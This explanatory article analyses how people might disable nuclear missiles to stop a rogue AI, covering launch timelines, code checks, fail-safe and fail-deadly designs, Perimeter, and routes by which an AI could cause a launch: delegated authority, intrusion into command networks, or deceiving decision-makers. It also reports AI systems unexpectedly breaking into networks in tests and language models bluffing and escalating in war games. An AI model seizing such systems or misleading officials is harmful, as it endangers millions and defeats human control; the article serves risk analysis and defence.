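# Disabling weapons to stop an AI from launching them

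## How a missile launch works and where it could be stopped

Disabling weapons to stop an AI from launching them is a hypothetical defence against a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. People would try to put nuclear missiles out of action before the AI could launch them. No government has publicly described a complete defence of this kind. Some parts of one exist because nuclear-armed states have spent decades guarding their arsenals against accidents, disobedient officers and enemy attack. Other parts have only been proposed. There is no way to call back a ballistic missile after launch.

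Where a missile launch could be stopped depends largely on time. The American Minuteman III is a good example because public accounts cover its launch in detail. It is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then sends its warhead through space to another continent. Its solid fuel lets it wait in an underground silo for long periods and still launch almost instantly, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III*.

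### From warning to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the fullest public timetable. It covers a case where Russia has launched missiles and the US president decides to fire back before they land.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are of an attack |
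| 4–10 | The president joins an emergency conference and hears the options |
| 10–17 | Radars confirm the attack and the president decides |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's command centre sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | ICBMs leave their silos |
| 50–60 | US warheads strike |

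Every step up to the turning of the launch keys relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to warn, order and monitor its nuclear forces. Infrared satellites detect missiles first, and ground radars pick them up some minutes later. Officers check whether the two agree because they work on different physical principles, so solar glare that causes a false reading in a heat sensor should not cause one in a radar. Agreement still does not make a warning certain. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from Strategic Command, the military command responsible for US nuclear forces, which says that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

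Only the president can order a US nuclear launch, and estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service (2024) say the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two to three minutes at best. The estimates seem to differ partly because Lewis counts only the time for weighing options, after officials have worked out whether the alarm is false.

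*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the president's decision becomes a launch order. The president proves his or her identity to the command centre with a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit". Officers there turn the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Including the unlock codes matters for the AI case because a message that passes the crews' checks also gives them everything they need to fire.

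Two officers staff each underground launch centre, and five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew compares the codes in the message with those on a sealed card from a safe, enters the number of the strike plan and unlocks the missiles. At the appointed time both officers turn their keys together. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that the two switches in the preserved Delta One launch centre are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. When a crew turns its keys, it casts one vote, and votes from two of the five crews launch the missiles. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead.

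After the votes, the remaining steps are automatic. The missile runs a last readiness check, explosive gas generators push open an 80-ton silo door, cables detach and the first stage ignites. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, the launch takes about 60 seconds. Knight-Boyle gives a time of as little as two minutes, measured from when the crew receives the order.

In *Minuteman Trajectory Simulation* (2016), the missile passes the edge of space 104 seconds after launch, and the boost phase ends at about three minutes, when the last main stage stops firing. A small vehicle then manoeuvres into position and releases the warhead, along with devices that disguise it on enemy radar. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space. This phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a missile fired from North Korea at the continental United States, according to the American Physical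 Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km and reaches its target less than a minute later.

A 1975 report from RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military, estimated that Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision (in the National Security Archive's 2019 collection of declassified documents). Blair's figures are fairly close, giving seven or eight minutes once two or three minutes of boost are added.

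If an AI could issue a launch order that crews accepted as genuine, it would skip the first 17 minutes of the sequence. Anyone trying to stop the launch would then have perhaps two to four minutes before the first missiles flew, unless the order named a later launch time. If the AI instead deceived the sensors or the advisers, the sequence would take its full time because people would still have to decide whether to launch.

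### Submarines, bombers and cruise missiles

Submarine crews need longer to fire than ICBM crews. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, give 12 minutes for the launch process, and Knight-Boyle gives about 15, with four people taking part. The flight can be shorter, though. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives 15 minutes for a missile from a forward-deployed submarine and 30 for an ICBM. Nobody on shore can reach a submarine's missiles to disable them by hand.

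Bombers leave by far the most time to stop an attack. In Blair's timetable, aircraft based in the United States begin releasing weapons 8 to 12 hours after the first alarm, and their crews can turn back until then. Cruise missiles fly under power through the atmosphere, like small pilotless aircraft, and defenders may never see them coming. Blair expects stealthy Russian cruise missiles, fired from submarines off the US coast, to escape detection all the way to their targets.

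### The always/never requirement

Putting an off switch on every missile would conflict with a basic requirement of nuclear weapon design. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never detonate in any other circumstances. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, two scholars of nuclear command, named the tension between these demands the always/never dilemma.

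The department limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a warhead receives its enabling and arming signals. That chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, or one in a million for a weapon in an accident such as an aircraft crash. Designers rely mostly on passive features, which keep the warhead safe without anyone having to act. Both limits apply only until the signals arrive. They cover fire, lightning and collisions, but they do not cover a false order that carries the right codes.

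Any new means of disabling a weapon makes the "always" requirement harder to meet, since it adds a way for the weapon to fail when a president wants it to work. Suppose, for illustration, that a disabling device goes off by mistake on one missile in fifty. If the faults are independent, a squadron of 50 loses one missile on average, which a military planner could tolerate. If a single signal operates all the devices, the same error rate means a one-in-fifty chance of losing the entire squadron at once. An enemy who learned to send that signal could also disable the whole squadron.

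Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a fear dating from the late 1970s that a Soviet strike on the US leadership would leave the arsenal "intact but useless", because nobody with the authority to unlock it would be alive. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, restate the dilemma as a computer security problem in which authorised people must always be able to detect a threat and launch a response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch. A remote off switch would have to meet both conditions, and it would become a target for intruders.

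Readiness also creates risks. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states which let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make unintended escalation more likely. According to Brown and Lewis, the Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy nonetheless considered and rejected keeping fewer missiles ready to fire, because an adversary might attack before the weapons were ready again. This objection is serious, but it depends on confidence that existing safeguards make an unwanted launch very unlikely. A government that lost that confidence because of an AI inside its own command system might reasonably accept a less ready force.

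### Fail-safe and fail-deadly design

A fail-safe weapon becomes unable to fire if it has a fault or loses its connection. The idea comes from engineering. During the Cold War, Time magazine illustrated it with the "dead man's throttle" on a train, which triggers an emergency stop if the driver dies and lets go. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bomber force, applied the principle to its crews. On an alert, they would take off and fly to a set point, then return home unless they received a coded "go" word.

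The Air Force's chief of staff set out the scheme in 1958, in a paper now public as the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. In tests, the "go" word had reached 95% of the aircraft. The drawback of the design is that in a real war, the crews it missed would have turned for home despite a valid order. He also noted that missiles, unlike bombers, could not turn back after a false alarm.

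In a fail-deadly design, by contrast, the loss of commanders or communications leads to retaliation. Britain's missile submarines are partly fail-deadly. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how each boat has safes holding the material for arming its missiles and a letter from the prime minister on when to use them. If the government is gone and the officers agree, they can fire. People still make that choice, whereas the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, in service from 1985, automated part of the retaliation.

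Cutting the links to a fail-safe weapon stops it, but may cause a fail-deadly one to launch. Outsiders trying to stop an AI may not know which kind a foreign state has built.

### Four points of intervention

People could step in at four points: the order, the weapon before launch, the missile in flight, and the AI's own computers and links.

Existing protections are strongest at the stage where a launch is ordered. Command authority, meaning the right to order the use of a weapon and the procedure that shows an order is genuine, rests on codes, paired officers and votes. These arrangements keep a human in the loop, which means the weapon cannot fire until a person makes a required decision. Their weakness is that the people who carry out an order can check whether the codes match but can hardly judge whether the order makes sense. Knight-Boyle writes that launch officers underground have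 almost no context for an order.

Weapons still on the ground have some protection too, including permissive action links, which are locks that prevent arming without the right code. Most other ideas remain proposals. Brown and Lewis list several, including pinning open a safety switch in each silo so that outside launch signals cannot reach the missile, heaping metres of soil on the silo doors, and storing warheads away from their missiles. All of these require workers and time. Because the launch process takes two minutes, the work would have to be finished before the emergency began. Isolating the underground crews would not be enough either, because command aircraft can launch Minuteman missiles remotely.

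A missile is hard to stop once it is in the air. According to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), the United States has no system for shooting down ICBMs during boost and only very limited midcourse defences. The American Physical Society found that the United States has spent more than 65 years and about $400 billion on missile defence, and that no system has been shown to be effective against realistic ICBM threats. Its study considered attacks of one and ten North Korean missiles, far fewer than an AI in control of a major arsenal could launch. A missile's owner might do better with a post-launch destruct, a device that destroys or disarms the missile in flight, but according to Knight-Boyle, this is not currently possible for US ICBMs and submarine missiles.

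The remaining approach is to disable the AI rather than the weapons, by shutting down the computers it runs on or cutting its connections to NC3. Operators would need to know which machines to switch off and which networks to unplug, and that may be hard to establish. According to Avin and Amadae, the systems that support nuclear command extend well beyond the launch centres, to relay satellites, planning simulators and the networks that bring news to officials. Some also serve conventional forces and get less security scrutiny for that reason. The AI would also have to be shut down or disconnected before crews accept a launch order from it, because doing so afterwards would not stop the missiles.

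## How an AI could come to launch weapons

An AI could cause a nuclear launch in three ways. A state could delegate the decision to it, it could gain unauthorised access to the command system, or it could give people a false warning or bad advice that leads them to order the launch themselves. Disabling the missiles would help most against an intrusion, because the owners would want to stop a launch they hadn't ordered, and least when an AI had misled the people in charge, because they would think they needed the missiles.

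### Current use of AI in nuclear command

The United States is modernising its NC3, but Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. The department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. NC3 cybersecurity is one nuclear area where work continues.

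AI could also be used in early warning. In existing systems, computers detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could add to these systems, some more developed than others.

| Use of AI | Status |
|---|---|
| Telling missiles from other objects by speed, shape and altitude, to reduce false tracks | Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 |
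| Combining satellite, radar and other intelligence to find threats | The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to develop it |
| Protecting NC3 from cyberattack | Under way |
| Comparing the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles | Proposed |
| Recognising faulty sensors from unusual readings | Proposed |

Most of these uses would affect the information people rely on when deciding whether to launch. None would let an AI order a launch or carry one out.

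Militaries use AI more in conventional operations than in nuclear command. During the 2026 war with Iran, according to Agahi, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. Avin and Amadae pointed out that some of the systems that support nuclear command also serve conventional forces. An AI-written assessment from a conventional intelligence office could therefore reach officials in a nuclear crisis even if nobody had approved AI for NC3.

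### Delegating the decision

A government that delegated the launch decision to an AI would have to give it a way to carry that decision out. In the American system, the AI would need the authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. Unless the government had replaced the launch crews with machinery, they would still have to turn the keys, but they would be a weak check because they could not judge whether the order was justified.

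One motive for delegating launch decisions to an AI is deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would retaliate if it meant the destruction of their own country, but it is harder to doubt a machine that will fire regardless. Earlier experiments by the same two researchers also suggested that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

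The same reasoning discourages a government from installing an off switch. If an enemy knows that people can easily stop the machine, the threat deters less. A state that delegated launch decisions to deter attack might therefore refuse to build a way to disable its missiles, or build one and keep it secret. The United States and China have said that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union's Perimeter system is a precedent for partial automation.

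Delegation would also weaken the safeguards that remain. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, sorts the protections in nuclear command into three types:

- **Integrity of command** means that forces act only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication and on hardening the systems that carry orders.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one compromised part can reach.
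- **Soundness of command** is a check on the order itself. More than one party may have to agree to it, or subordinates may be able to refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Torges writes mainly about armies of autonomous systems, but the distinction between integrity and soundness of command is useful here too. Orders from an AI with delegated authority would be genuine, so checks on integrity would not stop them. Soundness depends on people who can refuse orders. Torges argues that as machines replace those people, control moves towards a single point of failure at the top, where one hack or one misaligned system would be enough to compromise it. Commanders often resist checks on soundness because these constrain them as well.

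Disabling the missiles would physically stop an AI with delegated launch authority, because a missile with its safety switch pinned open cannot launch, whoever gives the order. In peacetime, though, the government could withdraw the AI's authority instead. It would need to disable the missiles only if the AI resisted, or if the system was fail-deadly and might treat a disconnection as an attack. In a crisis, the government might not have time to do either.

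### Simulated crises between language models

Games provide some evidence of how an AI might behave with launch authority. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

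Payne based the two fictional countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and many more warheads, while the other had larger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks. The crises ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a regime's survival. Nine games had no stated deadline, and 12 had one.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers or rankings.

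Payne also built in accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of ending up one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen. The opponent saw only the result and could not tell that it was unintended.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which would hit the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

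| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | Twice, by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | Once, by choice |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It lost to every rival when there was no deadline, and its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17% of games without a deadline to every game with one. Someone who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. This is a serious problem for delegating nuclear decisions to an AI, because a president who receives a nuclear warning has minutes to respond.

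The models also never made a concession in the tournament, though the ladder had eight conciliatory options. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

The game's rules probably explain part of this. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. A model trying to win therefore had a strong incentive to escalate and little reason to concede, although nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces. Payne also acknowledges that twenty-one games are too few to be confident of every finding, and that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest of the story. Newer models have since replaced all three models.

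Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so Payne's results may be more relevant to AI as an adviser. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

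### Breaking into the command system

An AI without authority to launch weapons would have to steal that authority or get around it. To launch Minuteman missiles through the normal chain of command, it would need to send a message with the right codes. If it only had access to a communications network, it could interfere with messages but could not write an order that crews would follow. It might also need help from people inside the system, whom it would have to deceive, bribe or threaten.

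Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their AI systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine internal tests. Those were corporate networks, and a launch order depends on paper codes and pairs of officers as well as computers. Still, the incidents suggest that an AI might attempt an intrusion without being told to.

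Containment and integrity of command are the most important safeguards against an AI launching weapons. Torges expects governments to invest in both because they protect the commander's control. AI cybersecurity tools for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could strengthen these safeguards, but such tools usually need wide access to the networks they defend, and they would already have that access if they went wrong.

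Disabling the missiles makes most sense when the legitimate commanders want to prevent the launch, because they would have the authority and physical access to do so. Disabling them by hand at the silo would be safer than sending a remote signal, which would have to travel over networks that the AI might control.

An AI's intrusion would be hard to recognise in time because it might at first look like an ordinary fault, such as the one that cut crews off from 50 Minuteman missiles in 2010. If the first clear sign was a launch order that crews had already accepted, workers could not reach the silos before the missiles launched.

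### RAND's extinction scenario

RAND examined an extreme version of this danger in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered three threats: nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

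In the nuclear scenario, an AI somehow gains the ability to launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. The team concluded that some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer still calls the outcome "cataclysmic".

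This conclusion is about what would happen after a launch, not how likely an AI is to gain control of the weapons or how well existing safeguards would resist it. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without humans. A single launch requires much less, because the AI would not need to want extinction or to outlast humanity. If it deceived a president, it would not need control of the launch systems either.

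The nuclear scenario also considers nuclear weapons alone, although the report acknowledges that "a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together" (quoted in The Sociable). A nuclear attack that left survivors could be one part of a larger plan.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, replied that RAND was wrong to use extinction as its threshold. The group argues that to take power, an attacker only has to break resistance, which takes far fewer deaths. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, roughly 0.01%, and led it to surrender. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. The group also objected that a more capable AI could use methods beyond the three RAND studied.

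The Rotterdam figure is a weak guide because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. But the group is right that an AI could do enormous harm with nuclear weapons long before it threatened everyone's survival. The group also points out that the full RAND report treats two nuclear dangers as serious: an AI deceiving people with the authority to use the weapons, and an AI gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

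### Misleading the people who decide

An AI could cause a launch by deceiving decision-makers, without interfering with the command system. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without controlling any weapons. The AI would only need to supply information to decision-makers who trusted it. Codes and locks would not prevent the launch, because the president's order would be genuine.

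The main safeguards are human judgement and the comparison of satellite and radar warnings. Using AI to combine the data could weaken that comparison. If one program processed both sets of readings and officers saw only its overall assessment, an error in the program could make the two sources appear to agree when they did not. Operators could avoid this by keeping the original readings in view and checking them separately.

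A false report has already led conventional forces to prepare for action. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Biddle adds that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

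The incident is evidence that an AI's mistake can pass through a military bureaucracy and prompt preparations for force while people supervise the whole process. It is weaker evidence for Biddle's claim that the incident could have led to human extinction, which would have taken a long series of further steps, including an attack on the ship, a Chinese response and repeated escalation by both sides.

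In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the cyber policy researcher Herbert Lin accept that superintelligence does not exist yet. They argue that current AI could still cause a nuclear war with people nominally in charge, because it can amplify existing weaknesses in human judgement.

One of these is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Another is the tendency to favor immediate goals. Saving troops or ending a war is easy to picture, while famine and the collapse of health care seem remote. AI adds pressure by producing warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. Some will be false, and even accurate ones may mislead. In one of the pair's examples, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried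 official takes the movement as a possible sign of preparations.

Slovic and Lin support the psychological part of the argument with a survey experiment from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Nearly 3,000 American adults read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. The options were to continue the war or to end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city, which would spare US troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and only slightly lower, at 27.6%, among those told it would kill 2 million.

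The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40%. The larger strike had made the smaller one look acceptable. When an AI system presents leaders with options, the choice of which to include could therefore push them towards nuclear use, even if every figure were correct.

The participants were members of the public, and a president with military advisers might decide differently. The experiment also did not test AI. It supports the claim that accurate information can lead to poor judgements, while the claim that AI would make such judgements more likely rests on reasoning and on cases like that of the Chinese ship. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more sceptical about the danger from AI itself, but also places the main risk in human decisions.

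Disabling the missiles would rarely help against deception, because officials who believed an attack was on its way would see it as disarming in the middle of a war. Someone who knew the warning was false would have to convince or override them, and an enemy could exploit any system that let outsiders override a president. De-alerting, which lengthens the time needed to launch a weapon, would help more because it would give people longer to discover the error. Slovic and Lin want institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their own worst impulses.

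### The case for a limited role

The strongest reason to use some AI in early warning is that the present systems make mistakes too. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, as Agahi notes, and an AI that recognised a faulty sensor might prevent another. It could also help analysts who have more satellite and radar data than they can examine during a crisis. If it ruled out a false alarm quickly, the president would have more time or might not have to decide at all.

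Agahi would limit AI to supporting human judgement. An AI may be good at detecting a launch, but working out whether the launch is a real threat takes political and military context that it may lack. Peters (2026) takes a similar position in *AI in the nuclear fight?*. He thinks AI could help people understand how a conflict might escalate, but opposes letting a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some of that analysis could be done well before a crisis. Payne, for example, thinks simulations could help researchers study deterrence, provided they first establish where the models' reasoning differs from that of humans.

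Keeping a human in the loop is not enough to make an AI's supporting role safe. Agahi warns against relying too much on automated systems, and cites the February 2026 US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, as an example of the harm that can follow when people do not properly verify the underlying intelligence. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Nuclear officers would have even less time to check an AI's work.

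An AI with a narrow role is easier to remove. If its only job is to flag suspicious sensor readings, operators can switch it off and keep using the satellites and radars. But once it combines the data, ranks the threats and drafts the president's options, switching it off in a crisis could leave officials without a working picture of the attack.

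## Who can order a launch and how the order is checked

A US launch order goes through two checks. Officers at the Pentagon's command centre check that the caller is the president, and missile crews later check that the message they receive carries the right codes. Nobody in this chain has the job of checking whether the president has good reasons for the order.

That follows from the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. Advisers join the emergency conference if there is time, but the president can order a strike even if they all advise against it. The main argument for this arrangement is that getting a second person's consent would use up some of the few minutes available.

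*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes the first check. The duty officer in the command centre reads out a sequence of letters, and the president replies with the response printed on the biscuit, a laminated card carried by the president or a military aide. The right response counts as proof that the order comes from the president, or from the next surviving person in the chain of command. An AI that imitated the president's voice would still need that response. It could not get the response from the card by hacking, but the command centre must have its own copy to check the reply against, and that copy must be equally well protected from hacking.

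The command centre then sends the order directly to the crews. If the president has chosen a limited strike, the order contains a selective unlock code, which lets crews fire only certain missiles at certain targets. The crews already have the keys for their other missiles, but they cannot arm, target or fire them without further codes.

### What a launch crew can verify

A crew checks that the codes in the message match those in its safe. If they match, the military considers the order authentic, meaning that it came from someone who held valid codes and that it specifies which strike to carry out. On a submarine, two senior officers must also take the firing key from a safe.

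A match does not prove that the president gave the order. The crew never hears the president's exchange with the duty officer and has to trust that it took place. The crew also cannot find out whether an attack is under way. If an AI had fooled the president with a false warning, the order would look the same to the crew as one given in a real attack.

If crews were asked to judge the reasons for a launch order, they would need the warning data and time to study it. A president could also no longer count on them to fire, which conflicts with the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

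Judgement has worked better earlier in the process, before a launch is ordered. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, judged the alarm to be a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that a report from Petrov could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation. Petrov could doubt the warning because his job was to assess it, whereas a launch crew receives only the order.

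### After the first strike

Blair and colleagues argue that the American safeguards weaken immediately after the president's first order, because a president who orders a limited strike has good reasons to authorise others at the same time. A missile might fail, its target might survive, or the president might be about to board a helicopter and worry about losing contact. If the president authorised several strikes, the command centre would send crews several unlock codes with instructions on when to use them, and the later strikes would need no new proof of the president's identity. Submarines can pause after firing one missile and resume without repeating the full launch checklist.

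The president could release a universal unlock code, which would let ICBM and submarine crews fire all their missiles. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command centre could then order strikes the president had never approved, and a submarine crew that had lost contact with its commanders could fire on its own.

Withdrawing the codes is slow because the National Security Agency has to issue new ones, and staff have to carry them, with the associated equipment, to every missile base and submarine. Changing the codes often takes a full day at an ICBM base, and some submarines may need days or weeks to return to port.

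Blair and colleagues worry about people who act out of malice or misunderstand an order. They do not discuss AI, but their argument also applies to an AI intrusion. Before a first strike, an AI would have to obtain codes that few people can release. After a universal release, every command post and launch centre would have those codes, and the AI would only need to send a convincing order or persuade a crew to act. Until new codes arrived, the government would have to trust everyone who held the old ones or disable the missiles.

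### Who takes over if the leaders die

An attack that killed a country's leaders could leave nobody authorized to use its weapons. Governments can prepare for this by delegating launch authority in advance. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances.

Delegating launch authority makes retaliation more certain, but it also means more people could launch by mistake or on their own initiative. It would also make deception easier, because an AI could choose to mislead a commander with delegated authority instead of the president, and that commander might have less information and fewer advisers.

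Much less information is public about other countries. In Britain the prime minister decides whether to launch, and the letters aboard the submarines give instructions in case the government no longer exists. The British government promised in 2022 that "human political control" of its nuclear weapons would continue at all times, whatever use it made of AI. The letters weaken that control slightly, because officers would be applying a prime minister's instructions to a war the prime minister never saw, but people would still make every decision.

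Russia's published doctrine gives the launch decision to the president. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly each have a briefcase that connects them to the command system, but it is unclear how many of them must take part in a launch. Russia's 2026 report to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference refers only to strict oversight by the country's "highest military and political leadership".

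China has disclosed the least. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, controls the country's nuclear forces, but China has not explained publicly how crews authenticate a launch order or who would inherit the authority to give one. If an AI appeared to be issuing orders in China's name, foreign governments might not know which Chinese officials could cancel them.

### Perimeter and the danger of cutting communications

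The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, delegated launch authority automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the following sequence:

1. Someone turns the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If there is no link, the system treats the leaders as dead and transfers launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

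In most accounts, the last step is for the officers in the bunker to launch command rockets. These would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles, so the orders would not depend on cables or radio stations on the ground.

It is well established that Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, existed and was meant to guarantee retaliation if the leadership was killed. How much it left to people is more disputed. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous because a human received the authority to launch, although popular accounts often describe it as a machine that fires by itself, as the name Dead Hand suggests. They also say that it followed hard-coded rules, unlike modern AI. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Russia has not published details of the current version, so outsiders cannot be sure when it is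 switched on or whether an officer still makes the final decision.

Suppose an AI got into Russia's command networks, and someone cut the links between Moscow and the missile forces to isolate the AI. If Perimeter was on, the cut would meet one of its two conditions for transferring launch authority. The other condition is that sensors register a nuclear explosion. That would be more likely than usual, because another country might already be retaliating for a missile the AI had fired. An AI with access to the sensors might also fake the readings. If both conditions were met, launch authority would pass to an officer who could not call Moscow to ask what was going on.

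Russian officials who wanted to isolate the AI could turn Perimeter off first, if they had time, but foreigners could not. Foreigners would also have to worry that Russia might interpret the silence as an attack, since a state that suddenly loses contact with its forces has good reason to suspect one. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's NC3 did so during a tense crisis. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit chose to launch a nuclear attack.

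Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as fail-deadly even though it had a human in the loop. The officer in the bunker could refuse to fire, but would have to decide alone, with evidence of a nuclear explosion and no word from the government. Fear of losing communications could have a similar but milder effect in the United States, because it is one reason a president might release extra unlock codes in advance.

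### Whether automated threats are more effective

Perimeter was a defensive system. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system too, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz examined a more aggressive use, asking whether a country could seize territory and use an automated nuclear threat to stop others from intervening.

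Their three survey experiments, which the 2025 paper reports in full, share a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In the first version, Putin does not mention nuclear weapons. In the other two, he says Russia will immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignores this warning. Putin keeps control of the launch in one of these two versions, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

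The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. Everyone read the vague threat and then one of the two explicit ones. Explicit threats worked better than the vague one, whether or not they were automated. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%.

Participants who read the automated threat put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the version with Putin in control, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20%, compared with 10.9%).

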